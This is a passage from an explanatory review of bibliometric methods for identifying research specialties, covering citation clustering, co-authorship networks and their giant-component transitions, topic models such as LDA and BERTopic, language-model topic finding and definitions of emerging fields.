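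Many algorithms start from a random point, so repeating the run provides another check on the clusters. Boyack and Klavans compared runs on a co-citation network of about 2.1 million documents using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two single runs scored only 0.32. Boyack and Klavans then combined sets of ten runs, keeping only pairs of papers that were clustered together in at least six of the ten. Two of these combined results scored over 0.80.

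The extra stability reduces coverage, because papers that don't repeatedly cluster with the same partner drop out. The rule of six came from trial and error. Requiring seven runs lost too many papers, and requiring five chained the clusters into a giant component. Even a perfectly stable cluster may not be a specialty. Small and Griffith's methods papers, for example, would probably have clustered together in every run.

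### Comparing clusters with known specialties

Some researchers have compared clusters with groups they already knew. Wallace and colleagues tested Louvain on 12 well-known authors from bibliometrics and 12 from information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents. Louvain put all the bibliometricians in one cluster and split the retrieval researchers into two, which matched a recognised divide between "hard" and "soft" retrieval research. Another researcher's method had divided the same 24 people into 13 clusters. Wallace and colleagues admit that their test was easy, because the 24 had been chosen partly for belonging to one field or the other.

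They then clustered the 100 most cited authors in physics journals from 1905 to 1911. Older clustering methods gave no clear place to cut the network, whereas Louvain returned groups that they recognised as specialties. One odd result was that Johannes Stark, one of the best-connected physicists of the period, ended up in a cluster with only one other person because he had published on so many subjects.

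Louvain returns several levels of clusters, from fine to coarse. Wallace and colleagues used only the finest level because it tended to look most like specialties. This choice is reasonable, but it let their prior knowledge of physics help produce the match between clusters and specialties, even though they say that their method needs no subjective choices.

Braam, Moed and van Raan (1991), as described by Boyack and Klavans, checked co-citation clusters against evidence other than citations by comparing the indexing terms and classification codes of papers within and between clusters. The clusters were coherent in subject and fairly distinct from each other, but they corresponded only loosely to specialties, and several could belong to the same one. Counting clusters could therefore overstate the number of specialties, whereas the resolution limit tends to make the count too low.

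### Is there a correct answer?

All these tests need something to compare the clusters with. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue that nobody knows the correct grouping for real networks, so researchers use labels instead, such as a person's department or a paper's subject heading. If the clusters don't match the labels, the algorithm may have failed. But the labels may also be unrelated to the network or describe a different aspect of it, or the network may have no detectable groups.

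For example, someone who judged the clusters of invented papers by the authors' institutes would mark the bat and whale clusters as wrong, even though the algorithm had worked correctly.

The standard example in network research is a karate club of 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers often judge algorithms by whether they recover the factions. Peel and colleagues show that one common statistical model instead divides the club into leaders and followers, an equally sensible split. A variant that allows for differences in how many ties each member has comes closer to the factions. If the only surviving record had been a list of the club's officers, researchers might have concluded that the first model was better.

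Peel and colleagues also proved two theorems. The first is that a network alone can't determine its true groups, because different processes with different groups can produce exactly the same links. The second is that all methods are equally accurate on average over every possible problem of this kind, which undermines any claim that one algorithm is best for everything. But that average includes networks that no group of researchers would ever produce, and Peel and colleagues accept that one method can be better for a restricted class of networks, such as a certain kind of social group.

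Wallace and colleagues believe that their method identifies specialties unambiguously. Klavans and Boyack accept that papers can legitimately be classified in many ways and that absolute accuracy is out of reach, but they still rank maps by accuracy for a stated purpose. Their view seems the most defensible, provided that the measure of accuracy suits the purpose. When the purpose is to find papers on a subject, shared wording and concentrated references are sensible measures.

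Detecting a specialty requires evidence about people as well as subject matter. Boyack and Klavans acknowledged in 2010 that both of their measures assessed subject matter, and that they knew of none for the social side of a cluster.

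## Co-authorship networks and the appearance of a giant component

Co-authorship is the most direct evidence of social ties among researchers in a publication database, and some researchers have proposed using it to date the birth of a field. In their account, a new subject begins with small teams that have no authors in common. Joint papers then connect the teams until most authors belong to a single connected part of the network, called the giant component. Judging this proposal requires knowing how analysts build the network, because some ordinary choices can make a giant component appear or disappear.

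### From author lists to a network

Databases list names, so the analyst has to decide which names refer to the same person. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* built two versions of the co-authorship network from each of four databases of papers in physics, biomedicine and computer science. One version identified authors by surname and first initial, which merges different people. The other used all initials, which splits anyone who signs papers in more than one way. For MEDLINE, a biomedical database, the first rule gave 1.09 million authors and the second gave 1.52 million.

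The giant component held 92% to 93% of MEDLINE authors under either rule, but the handling of names can change its size much more. *Resolving Author Name Homonymy to Improve Resolution of Structures in Co-author Networks* (2011) describes a network of about 18,400 authors in which separating people with the same name cut the giant component from 93.7% of authors to 76.4%. When several people are recorded as one "Y. Lee", that entry can join groups that have never worked together. Kim and Diesner (2015), in *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks*, found that relying on initials inflates the largest component and that Asian names account for most of the mistaken identities.

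The analyst must also decide how long a link lasts. In a cumulative network, two people who wrote a paper together in 1990 are still linked in 2010, so components can merge but never break up. A moving window drops a link if the pair has not published together again within, say, five years. The resulting network is closer to a working community, but a short window can separate collaborators who publish slowly. Newman used a single five-year window, 1995 to 1999, to keep the network roughly static.

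Papers with many authors cause a different problem, because they link people who may barely know each other. In SPIRES, a database of high-energy physics, the average author had 173 collaborators in five years, and Newman doubted that anyone could know 173 colleagues well. Newman therefore weighted the links, so that a paper with n authors adds 1/(n − 1) to the link between each pair of them. Among the eight invented authors, A and B wrote paper 1 by themselves and paper 4 with C, so their link has a weight of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. A paper with a thousand authors adds only about 0.001 to each link. By this measure D. Youm, who had only three collaborators, was the fifth best connected of about 8,000 high-energy theorists.

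Weights don't change the components, however, because even a weak link connects two authors. A thousand-author paper still joins a thousand people unless the analyst leaves such papers out or ignores links below some minimum weight.

### Measures and null models

Betweenness centrality counts how many of the shortest paths between other people run through a given person. In the invented network, D can reach A and B only through C, which gives C a betweenness of 2. F can reach H equally well through E or G, so E and G get half a point each. A person with high betweenness may be the only link between two groups. In the physics preprints that Newman studied, an average of 64% of an author's shortest paths to everyone else ran through a single collaborator.

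Homophily is measured by comparing the share of links that join members of the same category with the share expected by chance. Suppose A, B, E and F trained as physicists and the other four as biologists. Four of the nine links, or 44%, join people with the same training. An analyst can estimate the share expected by chance by keeping the network fixed and shuffling the labels among the eight authors many times. The average is 43%, so there is no sign that training matters. If the authors are labelled by institute instead, all nine links join colleagues, compared with the same 43% expected by chance.

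Shuffling labels can mislead when one category has more links than the other. The alternative null model keeps the labels and rewires the network at random without changing anyone's degree, as in modularity. If a large network has two categories of equal size, but authors in one write in bigger teams and hold 75% of all link ends, rewiring gives 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of links within a category, whereas shuffling gives about 50%. An observed 60% therefore looks like homophily compared with shuffled labels, but like slight avoidance compared with the rewired network.

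Assortativity is the tendency of people with many links to link to others with many links. *Convexity in scientific collaboration networks* (2018) reports that Newman found it in every scientific field he examined. Some of it results automatically from papers with several authors. If six people write one paper together and nothing else, each has five links, all to people with five links.

Ordinary rewiring destroys this effect because it treats links as independent, but a ten-author paper creates 45 of them at once. Newman ran into the same problem with clustering, which is how often two co-authors of the same person have also written together. A random model that allowed for papers with three or more authors reproduced about half of the clustering in the real networks. A fairer null model for co-authorship therefore shuffles who wrote what while keeping the number of authors on each paper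 and the number of papers by each author.

### The claimed transition

*Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) followed eight fields from their beginnings. The study collected papers by keyword and citation searches, and experts checked the results. It identified authors by first initial and surname and kept every link between them permanently, as explained in an earlier report on the project, *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008). *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) dropped one of the eight fields, cold fusion, and added nanotechnology and sustainability science.

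In each field, the number of links grew with the number of authors according to a simple formula:

E = Eᵢ·N^α

In the relation E = Eᵢ·N^α, N is the number of authors so far, E is the number of links among them, and Eᵢ is a constant for the field. The exponent α measures densification. As the field grows, the average number of collaborators per author stays constant if α is 1 and rises if α is above 1. This average, the mean degree, is 2E/N, or 2Eᵢ·N^(α−1), so with an α of 1.22 it rises by 16% each time the number of authors doubles.

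The largest component begins to include most authors at a critical mean degree, which differs between fields. Physicists call this kind of change percolation. Bettencourt and Kaiser take it as the sign that a field has formed, because they think people can collaborate so widely only once they share questions, concepts and methods.

| Field | α | Authors at the transition | Mean degree there, by formula | Mean degree there, measured |
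|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 114 | 1.09 | 1.65 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 915 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 1,460 | 1.93 | 3.72 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 6,285 | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 171 | 2.36 | 2.85 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 228 | 1.75 | 2.16 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 157 | 4.39 | 4.01 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | 61 | 5.01 | 2.03 |
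| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | 18 | 7.44 | 3.67 |
| Cold fusion | 0.99 | no transition | | |

Cold fusion is the exception: it did not densify or form a giant component, although its literature had 871 papers and 1,637 authors, more authors than eight of the other nine fields had at their transitions. The timing in other fields also suggests that a shared framework matters. According to the 2008 report, quantum computing grew slightly but did not densify until 1994 or 1995, when new algorithms gave it a common framework.

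The formula works less well at the transition than over a field's whole history. For quantum computing it gives 2 × 0.38 × 171^0.22 ≈ 2.36 collaborators per author, against a measured 2.85. Bettencourt and Kaiser say such gaps arise because the formula tends to underestimate links in small networks. But it overestimates them in five of the nine fields, and for scrapie and prions it gives more than twice the measured value.

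The H5N1 row is odder still, because in 2008 Bettencourt and Kaiser described the field as driven largely by public concern and perhaps still without concepts of its own. In the 2015 data it passes its transition with 18 authors and about 33 links, which a handful of papers could produce. For carbon nanotubes, the earlier account lists 25,464 authors up to 2005 and the later one only 4,190 up to 2011, yet α is 1.17 in both. Either the exponent hardly depends on which papers one collects, or one of the figures is wrong or was carried over.

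The 2008 report suggests postdoctoral training as a possible cause of the common pattern. Young researchers who change institution every few years write papers in each place and so connect distant groups. Biomedical postdocs last about a third longer than those in physics, which would fit the lower exponents for prions and influenza. Bettencourt and Kaiser call this explanation preliminary, but if it is right, a giant component partly reflects the career structure of a discipline.

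### Three stages of growth

In *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution*, Lee, Goh and colleagues (2010) tracked research on complex networks month by month. They defined the field as all papers citing at least one of five pioneering works, which gave 5,008 papers by 6,816 authors between June 1998 and December 2008. They left out 11 papers with more than 20 authors.

The network began as small separate groups, some of which merged into a tree-like giant component with few links between its branches. From about 2004, links between distant branches closed large loops, and by 2006 the component was becoming densely entangled. The average distance between two of its members settled at about seven steps. By the end, the component held almost half of the authors.

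A few papers did much to connect the network. Late in 2003, a paper with four authors from two separate components joined those components. A few months later, two papers by members of a European research project closed the first large loop. Only 2.8% of all new links merged components. Most collaboration stayed local. Of the new links between established authors, 47% joined people who already had a co-author in common, compared with 1.5% if the pairs had been random.

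Lee and colleagues also removed every link that its authors had not renewed in two years. By the end of 2008, 86% of the links formed by the end of 2006 were gone. A giant component still contained about 10% of the authors, but its membership changed quickly. Only 272 of its 1,195 members at the end of 2008 had belonged to it two years earlier.

By contrast, the largest component in two older physics topics, fractal surface growth and self-organised criticality, had shrunk to less than 1% of the network under the same rule, even though new papers and new authors kept arriving at a steady rate. A cumulative network would have hidden this decline. The moving window therefore gives better evidence of whether a group still exists, provided that two years is a fair guess at how long a working relationship lasts without a new paper.

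### Fifty topics found by machine

Researchers who already knew which subjects mattered had chosen all these fields. In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, Citron and Way (2018) instead used an algorithm to find 50 topics in the titles and abstracts of 189,000 condensed-matter physics papers on arXiv, an online archive of preprints. The algorithm used no information about authors or dates. Citron and Way then built a cumulative co-authorship network for each topic from the papers that belonged mainly to it.

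In 22 topics, including quantum computing, the network passed through all three stages and ended with a dense giant component. Another 17 formed one large but treelike component, in which the average distance between authors was still growing. The remaining 11 showed little or no sign of a giant component. (The text of the paper gives nine, which would leave two topics unaccounted for, but its full list has 11.)

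Some of the 11 are not plausible fields. Three had fewer than 100 papers each, and Citron and Way call them probable "junk topics". Another consisted of review articles on many subjects. Others, such as microscopy, are experimental areas that arXiv covers poorly. Citron and Way add that research groups in some fields may collaborate less, so an established field need not have a dense component.

They checked for poor coverage by repeating the analysis on 660,000 papers from Web of Science, a commercial citation database. Ten topics, mostly experimental ones, formed a dense component in Web of Science but not on arXiv. Six others formed one only on arXiv, including complex networks, the subject of Lee and colleagues' study. Web of Science files many papers on some of these six topics under subjects other than condensed matter. Only 16 of the 50 topics made the whole transition in both databases.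 The result depends heavily on delineation, the rule for which papers to include.

Citron and Way conclude that a "large majority" of topics undergo the transition to a dense component. On arXiv, 44% of topics did, and the share reaches 78% only if treelike networks are included.

The null model consisted of 100 co-authorship networks, each built from thousands of the condensed-matter papers drawn at random, whatever their topic. These networks behaved very differently from those of well-developed topics such as quantum computing. This shows that papers with similar wording tend to come from people who work together. It doesn't show that the appearance of a giant component marks the moment a field forms, since even a long-established community would look different from a random selection of physicists.

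Citron and Way also let co-authorship links expire. The quantum computing network kept its giant component when links lasted five or ten years. In research on transport measurements (how materials conduct heat and electricity), the large component appeared only if links lasted indefinitely. They acknowledge that permanent links are important to the transition they report, and that nobody yet knows which rule best matches how people enter and leave fields.

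### Other ways to get a giant component

A random network, in which links form independently of each other, also develops a giant component once its mean degree passes 1, as Lietz (2016) notes in *Scale-Free Identity*. In a field with α above 1, mean degree keeps rising as authors arrive, so it will eventually pass any fixed threshold. Someone who already knows that a field densifies therefore learns little from the appearance of a giant component, although its date may still be informative.

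Densification doesn't require separate groups to connect, either. Suppose every author writes one paper and no two papers share an author. The mean degree is 2 if every paper has three authors and 4 if every paper has five. The mean degree has doubled, but the largest component still has only five people. A trend toward larger teams could therefore raise α above 1 by itself. This is also why real fields can reach mean degrees of 3 or 4 before a giant component forms, whereas in a random network one forms once the mean degree passes 1.

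Bettencourt and Kaiser offer some evidence that the co-authorship networks in their nine fields were not simply random. Just past the threshold in a simple random network, the share of nodes in the giant component grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold. In the nine fields, they estimate that it grew roughly as the square root of that distance. They infer that the fields formed as chains of dense teams, each weakly connected to the next, though they concede that the data near the threshold were limited and noisy for most fields.

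A co-authorship network may be non-random even if shared ideas played no part in forming it. Lee and colleagues wrote a simulation in which new groups of three arrive, newcomers prefer well-connected people, and existing members mostly link to the co-authors of their co-authors. The simulation includes no concepts or discoveries, yet it reproduces the treelike stage and then the tangled one. When they weakened the preference for people nearby in the network, the treelike stage disappeared. Habits of collaboration are therefore enough to produce the three stages, so the stages are weak evidence for an intellectual turning point.

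The selection of fields is also a problem. Bettencourt and colleagues chose seven fields that had succeeded and only one that had failed, cold fusion, so the contrast between success and failure depends on that one case. A proper test would start with a list of young subjects, including many that later failed, and check whether the transition distinguishes the successes from the failures. Citron and Way selected topics automatically, so the analyst did not choose them, but all their topics belong to an established discipline, and they did not classify any as failures.

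The 2008 report notes that similar transitions can also occur in bodies of work much larger than a single field, such as all US patents or the whole of arXiv. Bettencourt and Kaiser concluded that a transition is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient, and called for evidence from more fields.

Missing data can also produce a false transition. In *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations*, Barabási, Jeong and colleagues followed mathematics and neuroscience from 1991 to 1998. The giant component grew year by year in both disciplines, though neither discipline was new in 1991. The database had no earlier papers, so established collaborators seemed not to have worked together until they published together again. Barabási and colleagues argue that most fields are almost fully connected from very early on. Missing data also distorts the exponent because,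 as Xu (2026) points out in *Partially Observed Sparse Graphs*, the exponent is a property of the whole network and not of a sample.

Bettencourt and colleagues avoid much of this problem by starting their records near each field's beginning. But limiting a network to one subject also leaves out earlier collaborations on other subjects. Newman traced the shortest path between Duncan Watts and Albert-László Barabási, two physicists who studied networks. One link in the path was a paper on spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet. A co-authorship network built only from papers about networks would omit that link. Some teams that seem to connect for the first time when a field forms may already have been connected through other work.

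### Fields without a giant component

Lietz provides the most direct challenge to the idea that a field needs a giant component. The study clustered 25,760 articles on social networks, published between 1916 and 2012, into five areas. All five densified, with exponents between 1.18 and 1.31. The largest component grew to include more than 20% of authors in social psychology and complexity science, but economic sociology, social network analysis and web science had no giant component. Economic sociology did not develop one even after 1998, when it densified with an exponent of 1.41, higher than any in Bettencourt and Kaiser's table.

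Lietz doesn't treat this as a refutation, because he thinks densification with α above 1 must eventually produce a giant component, and that the size of the largest component shows how far the process has gone. This is plausible for web science, which was young, but less convincing for social network analysis, which had its own journal, *Social Networks*, by 1978. If a field can still be forming a giant component 34 years after that point, the absence of one is weak evidence that no specialty exists.

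Authorship customs offer a simpler explanation. In physics, the head of a group usually co-authors its papers, which connects the head's students to one another. Supervisors in sociology often don't co-author their students' papers. Harrison White trained many of the leading figures in social network analysis, and Lietz found 12 of his students and mentees in the data, but White had written papers with only three of them. He never published with Mark Granovetter, whose 1973 article on weak ties Lietz describes as the most cited paper in the social sciences. A specialty is supposed to train its successors, but most of White's training relationships don't appear in the co-authorship network.

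## Topics found in the words of papers

White's students seldom co-authored papers with White, but they wrote about the same subject. Analyzing the words in papers can therefore reveal groups that don't show up in author lists. The simplest method is co-word analysis, which links two terms when they appear in the same abstract. It works like co-citation, with terms in place of cited documents and abstracts in place of citing papers.

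Raw counts of how often two terms appear together can also mislead. Suppose that, of 1,000 abstracts, 50 contain "echolocation", 40 contain "sonar" and 20 contain both. Chance would give about 50 × 40/1,000 = 2 abstracts with both, so the pair occurs ten times as often as expected. If 600 abstracts contain "method", including 30 of the 50 with "echolocation", that pair has a higher raw count but occurs only as often as expected by chance. VOSviewer, a free program by van Eck and Waltman, normalises links by a similar ratio of observed to expected counts. It then draws strongly linked terms close together and colours them by cluster.

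Each term has only one position and one colour on such a map. "Culture" means different things to microbiologists and anthropologists, so a single dot for the word would pull their literatures together. Topic models avoid this by letting a word belong to several topics.

### A recipe for an abstract

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. A topic in LDA is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. LDA treats every abstract as if someone had written it by this recipe:

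1. Draw the abstract's topic shares, such as 70% bats and 30% whales, from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to draw shares that add up to one).
2. For each word, draw a topic according to those shares.
3. Draw the word itself from that topic's list.

Nobody writes like this, and the recipe ignores word order. But an analyst can run it backwards, starting with the words and looking for the topics and shares that probably produced them. There are far too many possible assignments to check them all, so Griffiths and Steyvers (2004), in *Finding scientific topics*, used a method called Gibbs sampling. The program gives every word a provisional topic, then goes through the words again and again, drawing a new topic for one word at a time. The chance of drawing topic j is proportional to

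(n_wj + β)/(n_j + Wβ) × (n_dj + α)/(n_d + Tα)

All the counts leave out the word in question. In the first fraction, n_wj is the number of times the same word is assigned to topic j elsewhere, n_j is the total number of words assigned to topic j, and W is the size of the vocabulary. In the second, n_d is the number of other words in the abstract, n_dj is how many of them are assigned to topic j, and T is the number of topics. The small constants α and β keep every topic's probability above zero.

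Take three invented abstracts, cut down to four words each.

| Abstract | Words |
|---|---|
| 1 | bat, bat, wing, echo |
| 2 | whale, whale, ocean, echo |
| 3 | bat, wing, whale, echo |

Suppose abstract 1 is all in topic A and abstract 2 all in topic B. In abstract 3, "bat" and "wing" are in A, "whale" is in B, and the program now draws a topic for "echo". With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, topic A scores 1.1/6.5 × 2.5/4 = 0.106 and topic B scores 1.1/5.5 × 1.5/4 = 0.075, so the chance of drawing A is 59%. A is more likely because most of the abstract's other words are in A, even though "echo" makes up slightly more of topic B.

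If the draw gives A, the program might reconsider "whale" next. The other three words in the abstract are now in A, but "whale" still has an 83% chance of being assigned to B, because no other occurrence of "whale" is assigned to A. If "whale" stays in B, the estimated shares for abstract 3 are 70% A and 30% B. "Echo" belongs to both topics, with a probability of 0.28 in A and 0.20 in B. The program doesn't name the topics, so the analyst reads the most probable words in each and calls one "bats" and the other "whales".

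### How many topics?

The analyst has to choose T before running the model. Griffiths and Steyvers tried values from 50 to 1,000 on all 28,154 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published from 1991 to 2001. The model's fit to the text improved up to 300 topics and then got worse, as larger models began to fit noise. They note that the peak depends on α, β and choices such as which common words to remove beforehand. A larger β gives fewer and broader topics, perhaps as broad as whole disciplines, so β works much like the resolution of a clustering algorithm.

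Citron and Way tried between 25 and 100 topics on their physics papers and chose 50 by eye, because the results resembled known subfields. Their findings on co-authorship hardly changed when they used 45 or 55 topics.

Rerunning the model shows which topics depend on the random draws. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, fitted LDA to 6,520 AI papers that mention bias, using a statistical criterion to set the number of topics at 39. Only 24 reappeared in all three runs. Two readers then rejected six of those as incoherent or irrelevant, leaving 18.

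### Topics over time

An analyst can track a topic's popularity by averaging its share across each year's papers. Griffiths and Steyvers found that 54 of their 300 topics rose steadily and 50 fell. Climate change, gene knockout techniques and programmed cell death rose fastest. Not every topic was an area of research. The topic that best distinguished economics from other subjects consisted of general scientific vocabulary, probably because the calculation used only three economics papers.

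In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), Hall, Jurafsky and Manning applied the method to about 12,500 papers in the ACL Anthology, an open archive of computational linguistics. They ran LDA with 100 topics and kept 36. They then chose seed words for ten more topics that they thought were missing, so their own knowledge of the field helped shape the topics. They fed all 46 into a second run.

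Hall and colleagues found that probabilistic methods began to rise around 1988. The topic for probabilistic models and classifiers showed when this happened but not how the methods had arrived, so they looked up the ten papers from that year with the most weight on it. Six were about speech or had authors who had already published on speech recognition, so they suggested that speech researchers had brought statistical methods into the field.

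Another of their trends, in speech recognition, reflected the contents of the archive rather than a rise and fall in speech research. The topic rose sharply in 1989 and fell back after 1994. The archive includes papers from a workshop series on speech and language that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran in exactly those years.

Ordinary LDA also gives each topic the same word probabilities in every year. The dynamic topic model, which Blei and John Lafferty introduced in 2006, lets these probabilities change from year to year, so a topic can change its vocabulary and remain the same topic. But the model penalises large changes between years, so Hall and colleagues used yearly averages from ordinary LDA instead. The penalty can make a new specialty harder to date by spreading a sudden start over several years.

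### From words to embeddings

LDA has no information about what words mean. It can connect "sonar" with "echolocation" only if they appear in the same abstracts or alongside the same other words. An embedding comes from a language model that has already learned from a great deal of other text, so it can place two abstracts close together even if they share few words. BERTopic, a widely used program from 2022, builds topics from embeddings in four steps:

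1. Embed each abstract as a list of several hundred numbers.
2. Reduce the list to a few numbers while keeping similar abstracts close together, usually with a method called UMAP.
3. Cluster the abstracts.
4. Label each cluster with words that are common in it and rare elsewhere.

K-means and density clustering are two common ways to do step 3. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each paper to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its papers, and repeats until nothing changes. It always returns the chosen number of clusters, even if the papers are evenly spread. Density clustering, BERTopic's default, groups papers in crowded regions and leaves papers outside them unassigned.

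For example, if seven papers lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 50, the best k-means solution with two clusters puts the paper at 50 by itself and groups the other six together. Density clustering with a minimum cluster size of three finds the groups 1–3 and 10–12 and leaves out the paper at 50.

The analyst chooses that minimum. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) set it at 100 papers for research on language technology, so a specialty with only 60 could not have its own topic. The study then moved the unassigned papers into their best-fitting topics, so the result no longer showed which papers had originally fitted none. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026) set the minimum at ten, got 115 topics and merged them into 30 and then 20. Density clustering doesn't require a number of topics in advance, but here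 the analysts chose one afterwards.

Analysts often show the result as a two-dimensional map with a dot for each paper. Three topics that are all equally far apart can be drawn as the corners of a triangle, but four cannot be drawn with equal distances between them. In a square, for example, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides. Flattening an embedding distorts distances much more, because it has hundreds of dimensions. UMAP mostly preserves each paper's nearest neighbours at the expense of longer distances. A wide gap between two groups of dots is therefore poor evidence that their subjects are unrelated, and the size of a group is a poor guide to how varied its papers are.

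### Testing topics on readers

Researchers have long judged topic models by coherence scores, which measure how strongly a topic's top words tend to occur together. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) compared such a score with human judgement in *ProxAnn*. They tested LDA, BERTopic and a third model on 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US bills. For each topic, at least four people read its keywords and seven of its documents, named the category, and rated how well seven more documents fitted it.

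LDA did at least as well as the newer models. On the Wikipedia articles, its estimates of which documents belonged to a topic agreed best with people's ratings. BERTopic's agreed worst, with negative correlations for several topics. The coherence score was useless for judging quality, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.01. Larger language models did much better, and the best were about as reliable as a single human rater.

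This weakens one of Jarrahi and colleagues' reasons for choosing LDA, its coherence score of 0.36 compared with BERTopic's 0.02. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) gives some independent support for their choice. It used language models as judges and found more irrelevant words in BERTopic's topics than in LDA's on a standard set of newsgroup posts.

Language models can also find topics. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) compared LDA with two tools that do this, TopicGPT and LLooM, and with their own tool, BASS. In BASS, a person approves or rewrites the model's suggestions. They ran the comparison on bills that already had official categories. Purity is the share of documents that belong to the most common official category in their topic. The adjusted Rand index here measures how well the whole grouping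 agrees with the official one.

| Method | Topics | Purity | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 65 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| TopicGPT | 73 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| LLooM | 44 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| BASS | 46 on average | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| TopicGPT with a small open model | 317 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

High purity is easy to get with 317 small topics, as in the last row, so purity needs a second measure beside it. On a set of invented science-fiction plots, TopicGPT returned just four topics, including "Science and Technology". The 120 people who used the four main tools generally found the language models' topics easier to read than LDA's word lists. TopicGPT's scores may be out of date, because it ran on GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced.

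Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, tested later models, including GPT-5.4, on the literatures behind 100 published bibliometric reviews. The models described each cluster, and the researchers matched every paper to the description closest to its abstract. They then compared these groups with clusters from bibliographic coupling. The median adjusted Rand index was 0.05 when the model had only the search query, 0.08 when it had all the papers, and 0.18 when it also had the clusters.

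All these descriptions closely resembled the ones in the published reviews, so a convincing description is weak evidence that the grouping behind it is right. Even 0.18 is low, which suggests that grouping papers by wording often produces different groups from grouping them by shared references.

### One problem, two vocabularies

Hall and colleagues found two topics for machine translation. The older one, with words such as "dictionary", "analysis" and "Japanese", declined as the newer one, with "alignment", "source", "target" and "bilingual", grew. The problem stayed the same, but the methods changed, and the vocabulary changed with them. An analyst can't tell from the curves alone whether one specialty adopted new methods or an old specialty died while outsiders started a new one. To find out, the analyst would have to check whether the same people, or their students, wrote the later papers.

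Embeddings may bring the two vocabularies together. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used them for this purpose in *The Alien Space of Science*. They had a language model break 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, then used embeddings and density clustering to group statements of the same idea in different words into 273 "idea atoms". This helps in finding everything written on a problem, but it can mislead in a search for specialties, because two groups that have never read each other's work may end up in one cluster.

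### One word, several communities

"Alignment" in the translation topic means matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation. In more recent papers, it often means making AI systems behave as people want. LDA can put the word in two topics if the words around it differ. It did this with "bias" in Jarrahi and colleagues' results, where one topic concerns "bias fields", a kind of uneven brightness in MRI scans, and another concerns discrimination by algorithms. The two topics share hardly any other top words. "Robustness" should often separate as well, since statisticians use it when writing about outliers, and biologists use it when writing about organisms that survive disturbance.

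Communities are harder to separate when they share most of their vocabulary. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) began with 37,260 abstracts from the ACL Anthology for 2022 to 2025. They kept the 1,089 that contained at least two of seven keywords, such as "alignment", "value" and "feedback". BERTopic sorted these into 20 clusters, and removing the clusters clearly about something else, such as medical text or writing code, left 790 abstracts. Three people then read all 790 titles and abstracts and judged that only 497 focused on alignment.

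Even with keywords and topic clusters combined, 37% of the papers in the resulting set were off topic, which is a reason for caution in mapping AI safety from its vocabulary. The set may also have missed relevant work, because nobody read the 299 papers in the discarded clusters. Even in the 281 papers that Dönmez and Falenska kept for their final analysis, words such as "values", "safety" and "fairness" varied noticeably in meaning.

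### From a topic to its authors

A topic can be good evidence of a community. The topics that Citron and Way found tended to sort authors into distinct groups of collaborators. But those topics all came from one discipline, where people who use the same terms often work on the same problems.

Elsewhere, a topic may not have a research community of its own. *From systems to biology* (2018), which modelled 8,809 systems biology abstracts, says that a topic may be a subfield, a category or a type of research. Of these, only a subfield is likely to have its own community. Artiles and colleagues model ideas and people separately. One of their models learns which ideas go together in papers, and a second learns from authors' publication histories which ideas tend to go together in one researcher's work.

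Like the title words of a co-citation cluster, a topic shows that authors share a subject and roughly when they took it up, but not whether they form a group. A specialty may not even have its own topic if its members come from several disciplines and still use the vocabulary of each. To find out whether a topic's authors form a group, an analyst has to check whether their references and joint papers stay within the topic more often than expected by chance.

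## What counts as emergence, and how early it can be seen

A rising topic curve may reflect a new specialty, the growth of an old one, or an old one under a new name. To tell these apart, an analyst needs a definition of emergence. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, compared 12 earlier definitions and drew five attributes from them:

- Radical novelty: the technology works on a different principle from its predecessors, or brings an old principle into a new domain.
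- Relatively fast growth: it grows faster than other technologies in the same domain.
- Coherence: the people and ideas involved hold together over time and have partly separated from their parent fields.
- Prominent impact: it changes who works in a domain and how, even if the domain is narrow.
- Uncertainty and ambiguity: nobody can give reliable odds for the outcomes, and groups disagree about what the technology is for.

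The 12 definitions had little in common. Nine mentioned impact, but only two explicitly mentioned novelty. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022) reports that Wang adapted the list for research topics in 2018 by replacing prominent impact with scientific impact.

The attributes of emergence peak at different times. At first, novelty and uncertainty are high, while growth, coherence and impact are low. By the time growth is easy to measure, novelty has begun to fade. Rotolo and colleagues show that the evidence also changes over time.

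| Attribute | Evidence at the time | Evidence in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | experts' reviews, editorials, news | new clusters of papers or terms |
| Growth | possibly grants | counts of papers and authors |
| Coherence | fewer rival terms, acronyms, conference sessions | dense, lasting clusters; a growing giant component |
| Impact | only people's expectations | highly cited papers, changes in who does the work |
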